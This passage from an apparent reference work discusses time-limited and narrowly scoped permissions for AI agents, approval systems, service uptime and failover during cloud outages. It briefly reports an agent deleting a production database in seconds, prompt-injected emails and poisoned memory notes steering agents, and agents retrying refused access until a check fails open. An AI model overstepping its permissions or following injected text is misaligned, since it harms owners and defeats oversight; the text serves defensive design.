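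Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported results, and they say AgentBound is not meant to stop prompt injection. It might still refuse the harmful action an injection leads to if the owner's rules forbid that action. But if the rules let the agent answer customers at night, an email that tricks it into sending a customer the wrong file will arrive during a cycle with valid permission. AgentBound also depends on every action passing through it, so an agent with another route to the same account could bypass it.

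### Permission that closes with the subtask

Even an hour of access may be too long if the agent needs a file only for the first five minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it is done. "Lingering authority" is close to what this reference calls residual authority, but on the scale of minutes within one task.

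In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file of a program and then extend the change to a second file. At the start, it can use only the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks that a contract written before the task began allows the request, then issues handles. Each handle is a reference that works for one file, one kind of access and one grant. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. It refuses a request to read some packaging notes at every stage, because the contract doesn't allow it.

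PORTICO acts only on events from sources it trusts, such as a test that it ran itself or a person's signed-in approval, so the agent can't extend or end a grant just by announcing that it needs more time or has finished. If PORTICO allows a command just before the grant closes, the command could still take effect afterwards, so a system that handles several commands at once has to check again immediately before each one runs.

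To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro built a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back:

| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent could reread a file after its subtask had closed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted cases in which a write went through on a closed grant | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The same idea with a live model, covering files, version control and network access | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
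| Tasks finished, over 42 further combinations of task and model | 31 | 42 |

The results in the first three rows are perfect because of the design, since a system refuses a handle it has cancelled and accepts one it hasn't. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted write test a conformance check and says the live follow-ups don't estimate how often attacks would work. The tests are useful for showing that the mechanism works, but an owner can't use them to estimate how much trouble it would prevent.

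The last row is more informative because it shows how withdrawing permissions affects task completion. PORTICO failed to finish 11 of the 42 tasks, about a quarter, while the version that kept its permissions finished them all. The failures arose when a contract closed a grant too early, when it offered no trusted way to reopen one, or when the model didn't request access again. A better contract or a better model could presumably recover some of these tasks. Neither version acted outside the contract, so in these runs the owner would have lost the tasks without needing the protection.

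In a larger set of coding tasks that legitimately needed extra files, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. But about 8% of the runs under the fixed list went outside the task's scope, and none did under PORTICO. When all extra requests were refused, only 21% of runs succeeded. A narrow starting permission therefore seems practical only if the agent has a quick way to ask for more.

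Somebody also has to write the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If it has read a customer list, the contents may remain in its context after it loses access to the list, and it could leak them if it can still send messages.

### When the agent itself has changed

All these systems check whether a permission is still valid for the task. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask whether a permission is still valid when the agent itself has changed. An owner who approved the mailbox watcher in January approved a certain model with certain tools and an empty notebook. By June the account name and permission are the same, but the vendor may have replaced the model, the owner may have added a payment tool, and the notebook may hold hundreds of entries that steer the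 agent's replies.

One proposal is for each grant to set two limits at the start. The first is a ceiling, the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The second is a list of changes that can occur without suspending the grant. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling.

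Six kinds of change matter, though they overlap. What controls the agent may change, for example when it gets a new model, instruction or memory. The agent may gain a tool, or hand work to another agent. Outside content, such as a web page, may become part of the agent's lasting instructions. Its safeguards may weaken. Finally, the task may enter a new phase while the agent stays the same, as when a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it to customers.

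Below the ceiling, the agent's active permission can shrink at any time and can grow if the agent meets conditions set in the grant. Say the ceiling for the mailbox watcher covers reading mail, drafting replies and sending them to existing contacts, but the agent starts with only reading and drafting. After a month of good work, it may start sending to existing contacts. However well it works, it can't write to strangers without a new grant from the owner, because that lies above the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang require a new grant because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, and good work in the past doesn't show that it can resist a new attack.

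Their proof that the ceiling holds is short. If the symbol ⊆ means "lies within", then for any action the monitor allows:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permission ⊆ ceiling

The monitor can enforce the second and third links by comparing lists. The first link assumes that the request accurately describes everything the action will do, which can be wrong. When someone altered a script that Goose had permission to run, the request to run it stayed the same, but the script's effects changed. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor having accurate information about what each tool does.

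Zhang and Zhang took no measurements, but they list what a trial should record, including how often harmless changes would suspend a grant and how often users would have to approve again. Both could be high for an always-on agent. The mailbox watcher, for example, changes its notes every day. If every new note suspends the grant, the owner has to approve it again each morning, but if the grant survives all new notes, a poisoned one gets through. Zhang and Zhang suggest checking whether a change can influence a protected action. That is the right question in principle, but almost any note that the model reads before it writes a reply could influence one.

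### Approvals that no longer decide anything

Just-in-time access can meet its formal definition and still leave an agent with nearly as much power as it had under standing permissions. If the issuer grants every request that comes from the right agent, the agent can get the permission at any time, even though each grant is brief.

Five-minute permissions cut the mailbox watcher's exposure hours by five-sixths, which helps against a thief with a copied token. But hostile mail stays in the inbox until the agent next has access, so the agent still reads all of it, with valid permission each time.

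Automatic approval logs each request and gives the company one place to set limits, such as no more than 20 outgoing messages an hour. Its value as a check depends on whether the policy engine can refuse a request based on information from a source other than the agent. In the checkout example, that information came from the company's own monitoring. If the agent could get the restart credential just by writing "the server is down" in its request, it would in effect be approving its own request.

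Asking a person for approval each time is an alternative, but people tire of it. Gekker and colleagues warn that reviewers could spend a lot of time on actions they didn't initiate, and that fatigue and rubber-stamping would become a systemic risk. Experienced users of coding agents use full automatic approval more than less experienced users do, which fits this worry, although some may have learned which tasks are safe.

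An approval system can be safer when it asks for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Someone who reviews every request will see a harmful one about every 17 days, after approving about a thousand good ones, and might catch half of the harmful ones. If rules instead selected only the three riskiest requests each day for review, the reviewer might catch 90% of the harmful ones among them. Even if the rules selected only 80% of all harmful requests, the reviewer would stop 72% of the total while reviewing one-twentieth as many requests. The input figures are invented, and the result depends on rules that can recognise risky requests.

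Gekker and colleagues also suggest letting an agent proceed tentatively and undoing its work if a reviewer later refuses, which would keep long jobs moving. This works only for reversible actions, and the company has to limit how much work might need undoing.

A second AI model could review requests without getting tired. Requiring two human administrators to agree works well when their mistakes are unrelated. If each independently misses one harmful request in ten, both miss only one in a hundred. But two models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same planted text may fool both. If the first model also misses one in ten, and the second misses 80% of those (both figures are invented), eight harmful requests in a hundred get through.

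For this reason, Gekker and colleagues advise against relying mainly on agents to review each other. They prefer human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proofs about what a system can do. A reviewing model that sees only the proposed action, not the email that prompted it, would at least avoid reading the same planted text. Their advice is based on expert judgement, not measurements of how often models fail together. They disclose that some of them work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring and could profit from their recommendations.

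### Narrow and brief are different protections

Products that advertise just-in-time access often emphasise how quickly a credential expires, but a short-lived credential can still leave an agent enough time to do serious damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same rights would have given it far more time than it needed.

A short credential lifetime mainly protects against someone who copies a credential and uses it later, and against permissions that everyone has forgotten. A narrow scope protects against the agent's own mistakes and against anyone who tricks it, because those happen while the credential is valid. In the approval experiments, narrowing what an approval covered helped more than discarding almost all of the earlier approvals. So a company that can make only one improvement to an agent that reads untrusted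 material should probably narrow the scope first. A shorter lifetime may help more for a token that sits unused in a vendor's database most of the time.

Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents temporary identities with permissions specific to the task, instead of the user's full set of rights. Narrowing the permissions is harder than shortening how long they last, because a company can shorten every token's lifetime by changing one setting, but someone has to work out what access each job needs.

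### Where standing permission is worth keeping

Every request for permission takes some time and can fail, including when the issuer is down. If the owner of the mailbox watcher spent ten seconds approving a label for each of 20,000 messages a year, the approvals would take over 55 hours and would only prevent messages from ending up in the wrong folder.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would let agents keep standing permission for routine, low-stakes work where mistakes are easy to reverse. An agent would qualify through something others can verify, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a good enough reputation. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, it would get access only for the duration of the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a person or outside party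 had approved it.

This division sensibly saves reviewers' attention for decisions that need it. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, but sending an external email, trading a financial asset or deleting a database as irreversible. The mailbox watcher could therefore keep permission to label messages and draft replies, but ask before sending anything to an outsider.

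Reading is harder to classify. Reading one message changes nothing and seems low in stakes, but nobody can undo a leak. The Drift thief only read and copied data, and the damage came from the quantity. A rule applied to each action separately would have let the thief read one customer record after another. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on such accumulated effects as one of the two main gaps in current designs. A daily cap on how many records an agent may read would be a crude but useful substitute, compatible with standing permission.

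Reputation has a similar weakness because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They also propose that a system automatically cancel an agent's active tokens if its reputation suddenly falls or its behaviour looks suspicious. That makes standing permission safer, but only against trouble the system can detect in time.

### How common is it?

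Just-in-time access for agents still seems to be proposed more often than it is used. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, checking whether people can trace each consequential action to a human, whether the action stays within what that human delegated, and whether the human can contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably met all three conditions from end to end. The other main gap the researchers identify is enforcement while the agent is running, which just-in-time access depends on.

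Several of the products described earlier also keep an owner's approval in force after the task ends. NIST observes that companies' access controls have generally become more precise over time, but that broad permissions based on a person's role persist, and that moving to a modern authorization system doesn't automatically remove them.

The number of companies that use just-in-time access is a poor measure of how much standing permission remains, and vendors that sell the tools have a reason to define either one in their own favor. For example, a company might use just-in-time access for all 40 of its human administrators while 2,000 programs hold permanent keys. It could truthfully report that it has adopted just-in-time access, although 98% of its privileged credentials would still work between tasks. Most of the remaining work would be moving those programs, including any agents among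 them, off permanent keys.

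## Why do vendors and customers want agents always on, and what does bounding them cost?

Just-in-time access adds steps before an agent can act, and each step can fail or cause a delay. A company that depends on an agent may therefore prefer permanent keys, even if it knows how a thief could use them. Whether that preference makes sense depends on what the agent does at night and how many of its actions need a fresh check.

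### What the night hours are worth

Some of the benefit comes from agents working overnight. If a coding task takes an agent six hours, a developer who starts it in the evening can review the result at nine the next morning, instead of starting it then and waiting until three in the afternoon. Speed matters more for repairs and security. An online shop loses sales until something restarts its failed checkout server, and its contracts may also require it to compensate customers for downtime. An agent that guards against ransomware is needed most outside office hours.

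Pricing can encourage night work too. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* described a plan in which large customers buy capacity in advance. A unit of GPT-5.5 capacity allowed 50,000 tokens a minute and cost $750 a day, for at least 30 days. A customer who used all of it around the clock would get 72 million tokens a day at about $10 per million. Using it for only eight hours a day would raise that to about $31 per million, so running agents at night lowers the average price per token. Vendors that charge by the token also earn more when agents run longer.

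Once customers hand work to agents, they need the underlying service to stay up. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) points out that a chatbot's user loses a conversation in an outage, while an agent that fails halfway through a task can disrupt everything it was managing. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) warns that poor reliability may slow companies' adoption of AI for their most critical work. Vendors who want that business have to compete on uptime.

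### What providers promise and what they record

A service-level agreement is a contract in which a supplier promises a certain quality of service and agrees what it owes the customer if it falls short. The promise usually includes uptime, the percentage of time the service works. Small differences in the percentage amount to many hours:

| Uptime | Downtime allowed in a year | In a 30-day month |
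|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |

OpenAI promised 99.9% availability to customers who bought capacity in advance. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, as of November 2026, ordinary requests get only "best-effort availability", with no percentage. A higher tier has a 99.5% target, but Anthropic no longer sells it and doesn't offer it for several of its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's promises can also be weaker for its newest models. According to its *Fast mode FAQ*, response speed isn't guaranteed for GPT-6 Astra in the faster service, although some large customers can get credits if older models miss their speed targets.

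The penalties for downtime are modest. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure. If uptime falls below 99.9%, it credits customers with 10% of the month's charge, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a licensing consultancy. A company that pays $5,000 a month and loses five hours would get $500 back, probably much less than the stalled work cost it. The credit depends only on whether the service answered, and Redress Compliance argues that slow answers do more harm than outages.

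Anthropic (2026) recorded on its status page that the Claude API, which other programs use to reach the model, was up 99.46% of the time in the 90 days to 26 August. It was down for nearly 12 hours, which would be 47 hours a year at the same rate. In the 90 days to late April, uptime had been about 99.05%, which Uptime Institute considers substandard for business use.

OpenAI (2026) reported uptime of 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. These figures are averages across all models, customers and types of error, so a customer who relies on one model may have had lower uptime. The Next Web counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months. The average could still be high if most of those incidents were brief or affected only some users.

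An independent analysis of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot also found more trouble. Ookla, the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The increase is hard to interpret because the median covers the whole period, so a service that gained many users would tend to have more such days later on, even if it had not become less reliable.

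Uptime percentages can also miss failures that matter to the owner of an always-on agent. During an outage on 13 November, Anthropic (2026) warned that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that it had skipped some runs, even though API errors were back to normal. A separate fault at Microsoft broke Claude's mail and calendar tools for many requests over nearly 25 hours. A mailbox watcher relying on those tools would have been mostly useless for that day, and one such fault uses up almost three years of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% uptime target.

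### How permission checks reduce uptime

An agent that needs several services at once is available only when all of them work. Suppose the agent's own service has 99.9% uptime, the system that issues its credentials also has 99.9%, and the approval system has 99.5%. If they fail independently, and the agent can't act while either check is down, its availability is:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 0.993

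The agent is then unable to act for about 61 hours a year, compared with 8.76 hours without the checks. Most of the extra time comes from the approval system, and raising that system's availability to 99.9% would reduce the total to 26 hours. If the agent's availability were the Claude API's recorded 99.46% instead of 99.9%, the total would be about 100 hours, and the checks would roughly double the downtime.

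A sign-in failure can keep users out even when the model itself is working. On 16 August, Anthropic investigated a problem with users signing in to Claude and its coding agent, and reported it resolved about half an hour later. On 24 August, users had trouble signing in during two shorter periods.

Assuming that the three outages are independent slightly overstates the agent's downtime. If they always coincided, the agent would lose only the 44 hours of its least reliable component. The same assumption is optimistic for backups, which don't help when they fail at the same time as the main system. Two AI providers with 99.5% uptime would both be down for only 13 minutes a year if they failed independently. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September. The first fault at OpenAI alone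 lasted 34 minutes. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

Longer-lived credentials also reduce the work lost when an issuer fails. Suppose the issuer is down for 30 minutes and an agent that needs continuous access renews each credential only when the old one expires. With ten-minute credentials, the agent loses 25 minutes of work on average, because its last credential stays valid for an average of five minutes into the outage. With one-hour credentials it loses 7.5 minutes on average, and with day-long credentials about 19 seconds.

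Longer credential lifetimes improve uptime but give a thief more time to use a stolen credential, so early renewal is a better compromise. If an agent replaces each one-hour credential after 30 minutes, it can keep working for at least 30 minutes when the issuer fails. This works for steady access such as reading mail, but not for an agent that needs permission to restart a failed server, because it can't request that permission until it knows which server has failed.

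### Waiting for a person at night

If a person has to approve each request, the approver's time off causes far more delay than software failures do. Someone who works from eight to six on weekdays is available for 50 of the 168 hours in a week. The agent can't get a prompt answer during the other 118, which add up to about 6,150 hours a year, or 100 times the 61 hours in the earlier example. A request made at a random time waits nearly 14 hours on average, and one made just after six on a Friday waits 62 hours.

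Covering every hour with people at their desks would take at least four full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Companies more often have someone on call, who can sleep but has to answer an alarm. This cuts the wait to perhaps 15 minutes, but it interrupts the approver's sleep, and they may not be fully awake when they respond.

Waiting for approval can cost more than the action itself. If a failed checkout costs a shop a hypothetical $10,000 an hour and its agent asks at 3:10 a.m. for permission to restart the server, waiting 15 minutes for the on-call engineer would cost $2,500, and waiting until 8 a.m. would cost about $48,000. A shop facing the longer wait might well give its agent permanent permission to manage all the servers. But it could get nearly the same benefit by approving in advance only restarts of that one server, and only when the shop's own monitoring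 confirms the fault.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems reasons both to make them stoppable and to keep them running. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backups.

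Both articles cover only high-risk systems, such as ones that screen job applicants or score people's credit. An agent that sorts one person's mail would normally fall outside them. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company needs to check which date now applies.

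A company can comply with both articles if stopping an agent also disables its backup. Stopping the agent does little if a replacement starts a minute later with the same permissions.

Banks and insurers have stronger reasons to keep their systems running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025, requires them to have continuity plans, backups, and exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. It also requires them to limit access to what approved work needs, so a bank can't justify broad, permanent access just by citing its duty of continuity.

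### A supplier's power to switch off a model

A customer can worry about a stop control that somebody else holds, even if it reassures the agent's owner. This fear contributed to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

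*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the memorandum behind that decision, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and warned of hidden backdoors.

By August, the government had backed away from this argument, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such power. A model on the Department's systems doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the Department asks it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and cloud providers and the Department would test that model before using it. The court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

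A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate case under a different law. The court found, by two votes to one, that the Department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had earlier joined a brief on Anthropic's side, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

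The dispute shows that a customer may see a supplier's ability to interrupt a service as a threat, and that how real the threat is depends on where the model runs. Anthropic never switched off a model during operations, so the dispute is not evidence that suppliers do this. It was also largely about who decides how the military uses AI.

Most companies use models on servers that the supplier controls, so the supplier can cut them off, sometimes by accident. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) collects Anthropic's public notices. It records an error on 7 October that wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limit, after which Anthropic's services rejected their requests.

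An owner can stop an agent without relying on the supplier by withdrawing its permission at the service it accesses. For example, the owner of the mailbox watcher can revoke its refresh token at the mail service even if the AI company's systems are down. A company that depends on the agent also needs a way to carry on without it. The Department called Anthropic's products an unacceptable risk, yet gave itself about six months to remove them.

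### Keeping the agent on while limiting what it may do

Much of the apparent conflict between safety and availability comes from confusing service uptime with permission uptime. Service uptime is the share of time the agent is running and can respond. Permission uptime is the share of time it can take a particular action without fresh approval. The mailbox watcher can read and sort mail at all hours but have permission to write to strangers only when its owner is at work.

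The checks then make only a few actions more likely to fail. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions need a fresh credential and an approval, with the same uptimes as before and an approver always on call. About 0.7% of those actions fail at the first attempt, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.112%. A company that put every action through the same checks would raise it to 0.7%, and would probably conclude that just-in-time access is impractical.

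An agent that watches servers can have read-only access by default, which is enough to read logs, look for the cause of a fault and draft a repair. It could still leak what it reads, so the owner also has to restrict where it can send information. Letting it send alarms to one fixed address is much safer than letting it email anyone.

An agent can prepare a risky action at night and hold it for approval in the morning. The queue should store the exact action, such as a payment of $400 to a named supplier, so that nobody can change it after approval. The system also has to check that the action still makes sense, since a server that needed a restart at 3 a.m. may be healthy by 8 a.m.

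For many jobs the delay does little harm. If the mailbox watcher receives 20,000 messages a year, and 2,000 need a reply to an outsider, perhaps 600 of those arrive outside working hours. If one in 50 of the 600 is urgent, the delay matters for only 12 replies a year. (All these figures except the first are newly made up.) The owner still has to review the rest, and a long queue every morning would encourage careless approval.

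The agent could phone the owner about the 12 urgent replies, which means about one interruption a month. The agent would have to recognise urgency, and a hostile email will often claim to be urgent. A false alarm may wake the owner, but it doesn't send anything. If nobody answers, the request should go to a second person or wait, because an agent that treats silence as consent still has standing permission, only with a short delay.

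**Capping money and actions.** A cap works while no one is awake, so it suits work that has to continue overnight. It should limit the total between reviews as well as the hourly rate. An agent that may send 20 messages an hour can send 280 between six in the evening and eight the next morning, and 1,240 over a weekend. If its owner allows only 60 messages until the next review, it can send no more than 60 over either period. The service that sends the messages has to keep the count, because an agent that someone has tricked could ignore its own limit.

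A cap can also stop useful work, as the mistaken pauses in October did. A real emergency may need more restarts than a quiet month does. An agent that reaches its cap at night should therefore keep monitoring and call the on-call engineer, who can raise the limit for that incident.

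## What happens to permission checks when a system fails over?

Caps, approvals and short-lived credentials all depend on a program that checks them, and that program can fail like any other. Engineers prepare for breakdowns with failover, an automatic switch to a backup. But the backup may not have all the information the original had, and some checking programs have no backup. Their designers must choose what happens to requests that arrive while the program is down. A system that refuses them fails closed, and one that lets them through fails open. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, so that a power cut doesn't trap anyone inside, while the lock on a safe should fail closed.

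Google's cloud has failed both closed and open. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the safety-filtering service that all Gemini models rely on. Many customers got errors for almost two hours, which is safer than getting unfiltered answers. Failing open on old information is safe only while that information stays accurate. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with the system that controls it and kept routing traffic on the last instructions it had. According to Google's account in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, this worked as intended at first, and engineers saw no impact at 7:39 a.m. Eleven minutes later the network's layout changed in a way that no longer suited the old instructions, and customers began to lose data packets.

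### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google Cloud checks every request to its services. A program called Service Control does part of this checking by looking up the relevant policies and the quotas that limit how much each customer may use. Ventrata, one affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It released them region by region, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed. None did yet, so the gradual release never tested the code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

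Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and used a "red button" to switch off the new check everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Programs can avoid this by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay so that they don't all retry together, but Service Control didn't do this.

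Google recovered by manually bypassing the faulty quota check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. It later promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that the system can still serve requests when one check breaks.

Letting requests through when a quota check fails is sensible because most customers are within their limits at any moment. Refusing everyone does far more harm than letting a few customers exceed their limits for an hour. Google already requires programs that call its quota service to proceed when the service returns certain errors, according to its instructions on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language. Google may also produce these errors on purpose so that nobody comes to depend on the service's answer.

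But Service Control can check more than quota. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* also lists authentication, authorization, and whether an account is suspected of abuse. Google didn't specify which checks would fail open, though it presumably didn't mean that unauthorized users could read customers' files during an outage.

Even a quota check that fails open is a problem if the caller is an agent with wide permissions. Such an agent passes the authorization check anyway, so the quota may be the only limit left. Suppose an agent may send 20 messages an hour and gets stuck in a loop that sends one a second. During the 40 minutes Google needed to apply its fix, a working quota would stop the agent after 20 messages, but a check that failed open would let 2,400 through. Google's monitoring was also partly down, and the company posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began.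 Some customers who ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud received no alerts, so the agent's owner might have had neither a limit nor a warning.

An authorization check that fails open, allowing every request, would be worse for an agent with narrow permissions, because the agent would then have broad ones. An agent trying to finish its task might retry a folder every few minutes after being refused, which a person rarely does, and it would get in once the check failed. An attacker who knows that a check fails open also has a reason to overload it.

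Permission checks can be out of date even when nothing is broken. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for one of these checks, a policy change takes about 60 seconds to spread, and callers must not rely on the latest changes. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in far less than 60 seconds.

### How Microsoft extends access during an outage

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, takes a middle course between failing open and failing closed. If the main service is down, a backup can renew access for people who signed in successfully with the same application and device within the last three days. It refuses new sessions and guests from other organisations. Microsoft says renewals of existing sessions make up more than 90% of Entra sign-ins, so most users can keep working.

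The backup can't check in real time which groups or roles the user belongs to, how risky the user or sign-in currently appears, or which country a new network address is in. By default, it uses the answers from the start of the session. Suppose an administrator signs in at eight, loses the role at nine, and Entra fails at ten. If her access comes up for renewal during the outage, the backup still treats her as an administrator. Microsoft accepts this residual authority to keep customers online.

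Revoking a user's session still keeps them out, because the backup receives notices of revoked sessions. But the backup can't recheck whether a security certificate is still valid, and Microsoft advises customers who need to cut off access quickly to revoke the session itself. Removing an agent's owner from a group is therefore a poor way to stop the agent in an emergency.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about rules that require users to sign in again at set intervals. One page lists these rules among the policies that limit the backup, but another gives an example in which the backup extends a session despite an hourly sign-in rule. A company that relies on such a rule for an agent should assume it may not be enforced during an outage.

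Customers can turn the extension off for any policy by disabling its "resilience defaults". The backup then denies access whenever it can't check a condition in real time. Because the backup can't tell who is an administrator, a policy that applies only to administrators would then block everyone from the applications it covers. Microsoft suggests assigning such a policy to named users instead. Customers have to decide before an outage and can't test the result themselves, although Microsoft runs monthly tests on some of them.

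Whether an agent keeps its access during an outage depends on its type of account, which its owner may have chosen without thinking about outages. Microsoft's backup covers managed identities, which are accounts that Azure manages for programs running on it, but not ordinary service principals, a more general kind of account. One agent could therefore keep working through an outage while an otherwise identical one stops when its current token expires.

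### Having permission in place before the failure

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, designs its services for static stability, which *Static stability using Availability Zones* defines as a system's ability to keep doing what it was doing when something it depends on breaks, even if it stops receiving updates. For example, a service spread over three groups of data centres should run each at about two-thirds of its tested capacity, so that any two can carry the whole load if the third fails. Starting new machines after the failure is riskier because it depends on many other systems, including the one that issues credentials.

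Google's London region had a failure of this kind in October 2026. After one zone lost power, the work that moved to neighbouring zones used up their spare capacity and caused errors there too, according to Google Cloud.

AWS separates the control plane, which makes changes, from the data plane, which does the daily work. AWS's *Static stability* advises customers to avoid needing the control plane during recovery, since it is more likely to fail than the data plane. Applied to permissions, this advice contradicts just-in-time access, which grants permissions only when they are needed. AWS's *Appendix A* recommends setting up break-glass accounts with their permissions already attached, rather than attaching them when an emergency begins, because the program that attaches them may have failed. A company that did this for every agent that might be useful in an outage would have a great deal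 of standing permission.

The conflict is smaller if a company separates what a role allows from the credential that lets someone use it. On AWS, changing what a role allows requires the control plane, but issuing a temporary credential for an existing role doesn't. The night-watch agent could have a permanent role that only lets it restart one server, and request a ten-minute credential each time. AWS also suggests leaving the policies fixed and having the company's identity system mark certain sessions as allowed to use administrator rights. Both designs keep credentials short-lived without changing any permissions during an emergency.

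Short-lived credentials still need a working issuer, and their expiry can prolong an outage. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's token service had errors for 88 minutes at night and for another 88 the next morning, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Some machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't refresh their credentials before they expired. Redshift's automation treated these machines as broken and tried to replace them, but no new ones could start, and the affected databases became unusable. Operators finished restoring the databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the main outage had ended.

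AWS warns that if communication between its regions breaks down, customers may be unable to add, change or remove permissions. Long-term keys continue to work indefinitely, and customers can still get new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. This is the intended result of static stability, but it also lets an agent that has gone wrong keep its access. Its owner needs another way to stop it, such as shutting down the machine it runs on or blocking its network connection.

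### Two outages that automation made

In two well-documented cases, programs with permission to repair a system did most of the damage to it. Neither was an AI agent.

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its nearby network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub managed its databases with a program called Orchestrator. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), copies of Orchestrator elsewhere could no longer reach the one in the main data centre. They formed a majority, treated the East Coast databases as unavailable, and made databases on the West Coast the new primaries, the ones that accept changes.

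When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began sending changes to the West Coast. The East Coast still had a few seconds of changes that it had never passed on, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. Each coast therefore had data the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back. By the time engineers were working on a plan, the West Coast had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new data. Many applications were also too far from their new databases to work properly.

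GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer disruption. Engineers stopped some features, restored databases from backups, synchronized the data on the two coasts and worked through a backlog of over five million notifications to other programs. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the original break.

Orchestrator had behaved as configured. It had permission to move a database across the country, but its configuration didn't account for the applications being unable to cope with the move. GitHub afterwards planned to withdraw that permission while still letting Orchestrator choose a new primary within a region. A rule to wait a minute before acting would also have avoided this outage, but it would add a minute of downtime whenever a data centre really failed.

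The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database service that many others depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. One piece of software writes plans for which addresses to list, and another, the Enactor, puts them into effect. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that the work could continue if one failed.

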